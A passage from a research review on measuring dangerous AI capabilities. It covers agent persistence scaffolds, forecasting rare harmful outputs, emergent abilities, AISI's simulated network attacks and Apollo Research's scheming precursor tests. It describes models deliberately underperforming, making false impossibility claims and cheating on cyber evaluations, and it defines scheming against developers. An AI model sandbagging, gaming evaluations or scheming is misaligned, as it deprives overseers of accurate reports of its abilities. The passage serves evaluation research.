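| Run ends when the model stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Model has to continue | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Model also restarts, with impossibility claims marked as unproven | 51.8% | 67.0% |

With the original scaffold, neither model ever ran its own code on any of these 21 bugs. With the last scaffold, DeepSeek did so on two and MiMo on five. A pass/fail test with the original scaffold would have wrongly given both models a zero.

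The models were often mistaken about what was impossible. With the simpler continuing scaffold, 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's produced a summary that called some capability impossible. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of such cases, compared with 21.8% in comparable runs without such a claim. For MiMo, the rates were 13.7% and 28.7%. The claims may have led the models to try less, or the models may have made them in runs that were already going badly. Either way, an evaluator should not accept an agent's statement that a task cannot be done.

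Persistence raised the average cost of a DeepSeek run on the 21 bugs from $0.21 with the original scaffold to $2.82 with the last one. The extra turns also became less useful as runs went on. With the simpler continuing scaffold, DeepSeek earned an average of 1.57 additional flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Having to continue helped it about twice as much on the bugs that Mythos Preview had beaten as on the other 20. If this pattern holds for other models and tasks, the gain from persistence could indicate how close a model is to a capability.

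A model may also stop because it refuses to take part. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs from Claude Opus 4.7's success rate in their network tests because the model declined to continue for safety reasons. Counting those runs as failures would have treated unwillingness as inability, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

### Models that fail on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, because most kinds of help depend on the agent trying. A hint adds nothing if the model is withholding an answer it already knows. A model that is made to continue may produce more weak attempts. An evaluator who sees that help makes no difference could then conclude that the model is far from a capability it already has.

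An expert who picks among options can sometimes get around this by choosing the few messages in which the model doesn't hold back. If the model holds back every time, the expert will find nothing useful, just as with a model that lacks the ability.

A model that fails easy stages but passes hard ones, or does worse with more help, deserves a closer look, but these patterns by themselves are weak evidence that it is deliberately holding back. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with a hint, and nothing in that experiment indicates that it was holding back. GPT-4o's results on hacking exercises suggest that a gap between knowledge and performance is also common in models that are trying their best.

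Training the model on correct solutions to similar tasks is a stronger check, because it changes the model's behaviour directly instead of relying on it to cooperate. If a few examples produce a large jump in the score, the model probably had most of the ability already, since a few examples are unlikely to teach a long and complicated skill. A jump after thousands of examples is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the skill. If the score stays at zero, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been too weak to bring it out.

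## Extrapolating from small measured probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Almost every possible answer therefore has some probability, including correct solutions to tasks the model has never completed. An evaluator who can measure these probabilities can distinguish a model that would succeed once in 10,000 attempts from one that would succeed once in a trillion, even though both would score zero on any test of ordinary length. The evaluator can also try to forecast how many attempts it will take to get the first success.

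The size of a model's probability of success matters more than whether it is above zero, because even random typing has some chance of producing a working program. Evaluators can estimate this probability by sampling many answers and counting the successes, or by calculating the model's probability of producing a specific answer they have chosen.

### Repeated sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When the models always chose their most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%.

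Another model graded the answers, and with this many samples even rare grading mistakes matter. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful, even if the tested model never complied.

For a task with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This holds for one task at a time. Applying it to an average over tasks makes the forecast too high. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt. If every task had a 37.9% chance of success, Astra would have solved 76% of them within three attempts. It solved only 62.1%, because it solved ten of the tasks on every attempt and eleven on none.

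In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) allow for this by estimating how success rates vary across tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and devote most of the attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per task, using maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests. Their forecasts were more accurate than those made by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate, which often exceeded 100%.

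One drawback of the beta distribution for early warning is that it implies the model will eventually solve every task, so it cannot show that some of Astra's eleven unsolved tasks are beyond the model. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that every attempt starts fresh, so their method doesn't cover agents that learn from earlier failures.

The main obstacle for agents is the expense of repeated attempts. *PACEbench* (2025), a test of hacking ability, allows five attempts per challenge. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, AI safety institutes made ten attempts per hacking task and extrapolated the results to larger numbers. By contrast, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples. They reduce the number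 needed by applying a method related to multilevel splitting to partly written answers.

### The probability of a written solution

Reading a probability directly from the model takes much less compute than estimating it by sampling. The evaluator writes a solution, runs the model over it once and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. This can measure a probability of one in a trillion as easily as one in ten, but only for that exact text.

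Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the probability of a behaviour as the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that show it. The probability of any one written solution is one term in that sum, so it is a lower bound on the chance of success. The bound can be extremely weak. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole text has a probability of about 10^(−31), even though the model might solve the task half the time with other solutions.

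It is also risky to compare models by this number, which Phuong and colleagues used when expert help failed. A newer model may tend to use a different style or a better method, so the probability it assigns to an old reference solution could fall while its ability rises.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used small probabilities to forecast how a model would behave if it received many more queries than in testing. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Most queries have very low elicitation probabilities, and a few have much higher ones. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows, and the method estimates how fast.

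1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who later retested the method, use i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest of m queries.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, by least squares.
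5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but the score can take any value. However far the evaluator extends the line, every point on it converts back into a possible probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, which is a reason to try the method but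 doesn't prove that it works.

Suppose an evaluator tests 999 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million, the highest is one in 10,000, and the eight between them lie on a straight line when converted to scores.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 | Measured |
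| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | 6.14 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.09 | −1.41 | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.41 each time the share falls tenfold, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. With one sample per query, the test would almost certainly have recorded no successes, yet the forecast is that among 100,000 queries, the one most likely to succeed would do so about once in 60 tries.

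The ten points that determine the line can easily produce a misleading forecast. If the highest elicitation probability in the test had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, with the other nine unchanged, the least-squares forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 14% instead of 1.7%.

A deployment can also be risky when each query carries little risk. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%.

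### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out the answer. The researchers removed any query that contained a keyword from the answer, since an attacker would not yet know the answer. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

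They used three proxies for a harmful answer:

- the probability of one specific sentence containing the answer
- the probability of the keyword, given the query and the start of that sentence
- the share of sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere

The main results use the specific sentence. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

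| | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Log error, 100 test queries and 50,000 later ones | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| Log error, 1,000 test queries and 50,000 later ones | 1.37 | 2.26 |

The log error counts orders of magnitude, so an average of 1.7 means that forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. That is a large error when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

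The advantage over the baseline came from the larger tests. With only 100 queries, the top ten are a tenth of the set, so the line may describe fairly ordinary queries instead of extreme ones.

The method tends to overestimate, which suits an early warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

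The method did better at forecasting how often a query's keyword probability would exceed a given level, such as 50%, when few or no test queries had exceeded it. Its average log error was about 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. In forecasts of aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 queries, its error was 1.3 and the baseline's was 2.5.

One specific sentence is a poor proxy for useful help, because the same information can be worded in many ways. The researchers therefore ran a smaller check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and looking for the keyword anywhere in them. The log error fell to 0.17, compared with 0.47 from assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest. When the maximum was below 50% in the test but above it later, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

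This check is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but the error is small partly because the range of probabilities was easier to forecast. The researchers took at most 500 samples per query, so the lowest nonzero probability they could measure was 0.2%, which left less room for the forecast to be wrong by several orders of magnitude. An answer may also contain the keyword and still be wrong or useless.

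### When later queries differ from the test

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. It extrapolates to a larger number of queries but can't account for kinds of query that the test left out. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, and the ten highest scores will then give no sign that it exists.

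Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates when forecasting from real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, about eight times as many, and the result was too low by a factor of more than 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

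They also worked out where such errors come from. Random variation among the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' results. Missing a rare kind of query in the test makes it too low. Curvature in the true relationship can make it too high or too low, so an evaluator can't be sure that a trend continues just because the ten points lie close to a straight line.

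Adaptive users are a more serious problem because they look for the queries that the test missed. The queries in the 2025 study did not adapt to the model's answers, whereas a user who gets a refusal can reword the request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective wording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^(−12) to 0.15%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* likewise reports that estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution of prompts.

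Developers can make the test more representative by replaying real conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were more accurate than assuming no change. For smaller changes, this was true in only 3 of 9 categories. Past conversations are a good guide to ordinary use, but they may contain few or no attempts by capable attackers, and none by people who will start using a model only once it can do more.

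### Rare willingness and rare ability

A low elicitation probability can mean that the model rarely complies with the request or that it rarely answers correctly when it does. Suppose model A complies 0.1% of the time and is then correct 90% of the time, while model B complies 90% of the time and is then correct 0.1% of the time. Both have an elicitation probability of 0.09%. If an attacker finds a way around the refusals, A will be correct 90% of the time and B 0.1% of the time.

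If the capability is a dangerous one, A already has it, and the low probability measures only how well A's safeguards work. To measure how close a model is to acquiring the capability, an evaluator should therefore test a version that does not refuse. Jones and colleagues average their errors across safety-trained models and base models, so those averages do not separate refusal from lack of ability as causes of a low probability.

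The newer methods for measuring rare behaviour are mostly suited to measuring willingness, because they require a related model in which the behaviour is common. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then apply importance sampling to the altered model's answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues start from a model that developers have trained to avoid a particular failure. They reverse the effect of that training until the failure is common, measure how often it occurs, and extrapolate back to the original model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded outputs.

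This works because the earlier model already had the behaviour and the training suppressed it. If a model has not yet learned to carry out an attack, there may be no earlier version in which success was common, and removing its refusals will not create the missing skill.

An ability that rarely succeeds also matters less when the user cannot recognise a success. An attacker who samples 1,000 programs can run them all and keep the one that works, but someone who samples 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions, of which one is correct, may have no safe or affordable way to identify the correct set.

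### Long agent tasks

An agent writes commands, receives replies and changes its plan, and many different runs can succeed, so an evaluator cannot find its chance of success by reading the probability of a single answer. An evaluator could calculate the probability that the agent would write every command in one successful transcript, with the replies held fixed. But the agent may write many thousands of tokens in a transcript, so this lower bound on its chance of success would usually be far too small to be useful.

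Importance sampling has a similar difficulty. An evaluator might collect successful runs from a stronger model and weight each run by how much less likely the weaker model is to produce it. The weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios for every token. If the weaker model gives each of 10,000 tokens a probability only 1% lower, the weight is about 10^(−44). Small differences between runs would then change the weight by many orders of magnitude, and a few runs would dominate the estimate.

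In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem by training an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event while limiting how far it departs from the original at each token. They cite failures of autonomous agents as motivation, but their experiments used ordinary text from two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They measured events as rare as one in a billion, and for the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude on average. The method needs a signal that rewards progress towards the event before it happens, which may be hard to define for a long attack.

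Angell and colleagues leave to future work both multi-turn conversations and models that reason before they answer. A reasoning model's probability of giving an answer is an average over all the reasoning that might come before it, so measuring that probability directly, without the reasoning, can seriously understate the model's ability.

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the straight-line forecast to an agent in a simple grid world, where it had to reach a goal without stepping into traps. They measured the agent's expected loss compared with the best possible result, rather than the probability of a chosen answer, and each grid layout served as a query. This approach doesn't need a written solution, but realistic computer networks are much harder than grids to generate and run in large numbers.

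For current agents, it is more practical to measure small probabilities within a short stage of the task. An evaluator can start the agent from a prepared state, sample its next few commands thousands of times, and use the result in an estimate of full success. This takes much less compute than running the whole task that many times. The method resembles the keyword proxy, which gives the model the start of a sentence and measures the probability of the decisive word. In both cases, the measured probability applies only if the model can reach that point by itself.

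## Whether early scores have predicted later success

When a model fails a dangerous task, its developer usually wants to know how soon a later model will succeed. For a few tasks, researchers can now compare the partial results of failing models with how their successors performed. Researchers were already debating whether abilities build up gradually or appear all at once. If they appeared all at once, a graded score could give no warning.

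### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones seemed to lack. Performance on these tasks stayed close to random guessing until models reached a certain size, then jumped. Wei's team called the abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the debate that followed and gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

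Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of these jumps. A four-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability d, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability d⁴. On that assumption, the reported scores imply the following accuracy per digit.

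| Parameters | Whole answers right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Roughly doubling the model's size added 21 points to the accuracy per digit, and a further 13-fold increase added 42. The last column shows no sudden jump.

Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, and performance then improved much more smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right, just as an agent that fails ten runs may succeed on the hundredth.

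Berti and colleagues doubt that the new score measures arithmetic. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 needs only one token changed, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also object that some of the smooth curves are plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that it matters whether a measure reflects mastery of the task, not only whether it is smooth. A score for a simulated attack has the same weakness if it gives credit for steps that don't bring the agent closer to its goal.

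Other researchers have found jumps that smooth measures don't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared three models' test scores throughout training with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

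For the exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability can rise by any small amount, but it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, so an evaluator who watched only this score would have had no warning. The loss fell throughout, but the evaluator would have had to know in advance which value mattered. The 2.2 figure also applies only to models trained on the same text with the same design. Berti and colleagues cite another experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

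*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. It trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The chance of succeeding rose smoothly with size, so a developer who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump in ability.

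This would mean that even a perfect test of one model can miss how close its developer is to producing a model with the dangerous ability. If 20% of training runs at some size produce a model with the ability, a developer that trains one model will probably get one without it, but the next run could succeed at the same size. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times to measure that percentage, although developers could do this with small models.

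Studies that pool many models tend to find that scores rise smoothly with model size. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared several thousand open models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models that gained an ability at different sizes would produce a smooth curve even if each gained it suddenly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Schaeffer and his co-authors had acknowledged that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Most of the experiments used small models and short questions, so they don't settle how abilities develop in agents that carry out long attacks.

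Raising an agent's token budget can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, average success across all the tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, but about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who looked at only one of those tasks would have seen a sudden jump in ability, although the model had not changed.

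### Steps completed on the 32-step network

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, is a better test of graded scores for agents. AISI began counting the steps that models completed before any model had finished the attack, and kept counting after one did.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased a model's average by up to 59%. No run completed every step, and the best one completed 22.

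The table adds the later results, all from runs of up to 100 million tokens. The figures for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
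| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July 2026, four closed models had completed the attack. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

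The two token budgets need separate trends, because comparing GPT-4o's 1.7 steps with Opus 4.6's 16 would mix the models' progress with the effect of a tenfold increase in computation. The averages at 100 million tokens are also less certain for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI ran only five times each at that budget, compared with 15 times each at 10 million.

AISI also changed its estimate of how long the attack would take a human expert, from 14 hours in the first paper to 20 hours in April. This would change any score based on human time, but not the step counts. Under the first estimate, the best run by February had completed 69% of the steps but only about 6 of the 14 hours of work, or 43%, because the last ten steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22.

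### What an average of 16 steps implied

If an agent passes every step with the same probability and stops at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies an end-to-end success rate of about 22%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs. An agent with a 22% success rate would fail all ten about 9% of the time, so these failures alone are weak evidence against the estimate.

Counting passes and failures directly gives a lower estimate. If each run ended at its first failure, Opus 4.6 passed 160 steps and failed ten. That is a reliability of 94.1% per step, which implies an end-to-end success rate of 14%. An agent with that success rate would fail all ten runs 21% of the time.

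The best run is more informative than the number of failures. If an agent were equally likely to succeed at every step and averaged 16 steps, it would get past step 22 in a third of its runs, and there would be only a 2% chance that none of ten runs did so. In AISI's first paper, no model got past step 22. That paper may not include all ten runs behind Opus 4.6's later average, so the 2% is only a rough guide. Still, the result suggests that some of the later steps were much harder for Opus 4.6 than the earlier ones, in which case its real success rate was well below 14%.

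The results for Mythos Preview suggest something similar. It completed roughly 220 steps in ten runs, 96 of them in the three runs where it finished the attack. In the other seven it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Over the ten runs it completed 60 more steps than Opus 4.6, and about 48 of those came from the three runs it finished. Kimi K3 finished the attack once, but in its other nine runs it averaged about 15 steps, fewer than Opus 4.6. One finished run in ten could easily be luck, so this does not show that Kimi K3 is a better attacker than Opus 4.6.

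The example also leaves out retries and token budgets. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, which would imply a success rate of about 5%. But AISI reports that no model has completed the network with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no successes, even for Mythos Preview.

It can also be hard to tell why a model stops where it does. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the step count doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Liu and colleagues found that the AI systems they tested on simulated networks struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in, and that results varied a lot from run to run.

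AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Some completed steps may therefore overstate a model's ability to attack the network as intended. AISI treats this as a problem that grows as models become more capable.

Despite these problems, the step counts were more useful than a pass/fail test, on which Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o would both have scored zero. A developer who took an average of 16 steps as a sign that complete attacks might be close would have been right, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

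A developer who used the averages to predict when a model would first finish a run could have been badly wrong. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, and at that pace it would take another four years to reach 32. But a model can finish some runs while its average is still below 32, and AISI's tests with larger budgets had already shown that the lower budget was limiting models' performance.

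### The seven-step industrial network

The step counts gave much less warning on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, where the attack has seven steps. In AISI's first paper, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. They were the first models to complete any steps reliably, so even the step count had been close to zero until then.

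If a model is equally likely to complete each step it reaches, an average of 1.3 steps out of seven implies a success rate of about 2%. In May 2026, about three months after the last models in the first paper were released, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

By February, the best models had completed about half of the steps on one network and less than a fifth on the other, but AISI reported the first complete runs on the two networks only about a month apart. The share of steps completed was a poor predictor of which of the two attacks would be completed first, or how far apart the first successes would be.

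One likely reason is that the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so its step count gave little information about how it would do on the rest of the attack. AISI did not publish the average number of steps completed by that version or the newer one. The score would have given a short warning if the April version was completing four or five steps, but none if it was still completing one or two.

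AISI concludes that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release. A developer that tests only the first version of a model could miss a change as large as the one on Cooling Tower.

### A jump that remained in a combined score

If all-or-nothing scoring had caused the apparent jump in hacking ability in April 2026, an index combining many tests should have shown steadier progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It scored AISI's networks by the average number of steps completed and ExploitBench by the average share of flags earned. Many of the other benchmarks score each task pass/fail, but averaging over dozens or hundreds of tasks makes their overall scores change more gradually.

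Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Both models were also well above the earlier trend in AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task models can complete. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress.

The jump remained even with graded scores and averages. Extending a straight line through the earlier index values would have put a model this strong at around November. A forecast seven months late could leave a developer with none of the time it had set aside to prepare safeguards.

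But Epoch AI's index doesn't show that the ability appeared all at once within Anthropic. The index also includes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5. Testing models during training could therefore reveal intermediate stages that can't be seen from released models alone. Much of the gain also came from four benchmarks, including ExploitBench and AISI's networks, so the size of the jump depends on which tests the index includes.

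### A back-test of precursor tests for scheming

Some warnings come from precursor tests, which measure a skill that evaluators think the dangerous capability requires and expect to appear first. If they are right that the skill is necessary, a model that lacks it cannot have the capability, and a developer can wait for the precursor score to rise before worrying about the rest of the capability.

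Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether early scores predicted later results in the organisation's own tests. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers or users to pursue a goal of its own. In May 2024 it built precursor tests for two skills it thought scheming would require, and that December it published tests of scheming itself.

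The first skill was reasoning about oneself. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter garbles that word in everything the model writes. The model must notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The second skill was keeping track of what other people know. In one task, the model reads a doctor's email and orders supplies for a gender reveal party. It must hide the baby's sex from the user, which includes deleting the emails that reveal it.

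The scheming tests measured whether a model used deception or sabotage to pursue its goal after discovering that its developers or users wanted something else. Both sets of tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on each test.

Apollo Research then looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm, supporting a claim such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on scheming". It tried a grid of ten precursor thresholds and ten scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, meaning models that exceeded the scheming threshold without reaching the precursor threshold. But many of these pairs were almost trivial, with a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. More useful pairs often had miss rates that Apollo Research considered unacceptable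 for high-risk decisions.

The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting scheming scores, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. A precursor score should usually be higher than the score on the capability it is meant to precede, and this mostly held for the easy and medium versions but not for the hard ones. Many of the hard tasks depended on a single unusual insight that a model could scheme without having. On the filter task, for example, even very capable models often scored zero because, without a hint, they did not check whether something was changing their output.

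A precursor test can miss a dangerous capability even if the skill it targets is necessary for that capability, because the test may require more of the skill than the capability does. A low score on a harder test is therefore less reassuring.

Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a general index of model intelligence, while scheming scores had a correlation of 0.41, which was not statistically significant. Squared, these correlations mean that general ability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores and about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. The precursor tests may have mostly measured how capable a model was overall.

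Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests measure both ability and willingness. A model that could scheme but doesn't will score low, which weakens any prediction based on skills. Unwillingness can explain false alarms, where the precursor score is high and the scheming score is low, but it cannot explain misses, because a model that schemes in the test is both willing and able.

Apollo Research points out other limits of the study. It was a research note with less rigorous analysis than a full paper, it covered few tests, and both sets of tests had flaws. Other precursor tests might predict scheming better. But the researchers searched for good thresholds and predictors after seeing the scheming results. In real use, an evaluator would have to choose them beforehand, so the predictions would probably be worse.

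Apollo Research recommends trying to build a direct test of a capability before settling for a test of a precursor. This is sensible when the capability is simple enough for current models to show some of it. If every model scores zero on the direct test, an evaluator would still need graded scores or one of the other methods.

### Single skills and whole attacks

Tests of component skills have also predicted performance on whole attacks imperfectly. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, each testing a specific skill, and on its simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it averaged 11 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, about the same as the older Opus 4.5.

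DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, showed a similar gap. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the less capable Sonnet 4.5 on the network. Predicting the network results from the short-task scores would have meant overestimating both open models. The short tasks had a much smaller token budget, but AISI found that a larger budget did not change which closed models the open ones matched. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because there are only a few networks.

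Component tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the flags but never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 browser-engine bugs. Yet it took over the whole network in The Last Ones in one of ten runs. That takeover evidently didn't require an attack on a browser engine, so the model's failure to run its own code on ExploitBench could not rule out the whole attack.

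In at least one case, partial progress on long tasks came before success. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack in one set of challenges but never solved any of them. Kimi K3, a later model from a different company, did better on the same set, mainly because it could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. On the harder FrontierCyber set, Kimi K3 made real progress but had no confirmed solutions, much like GLM-5.2 on the first set.

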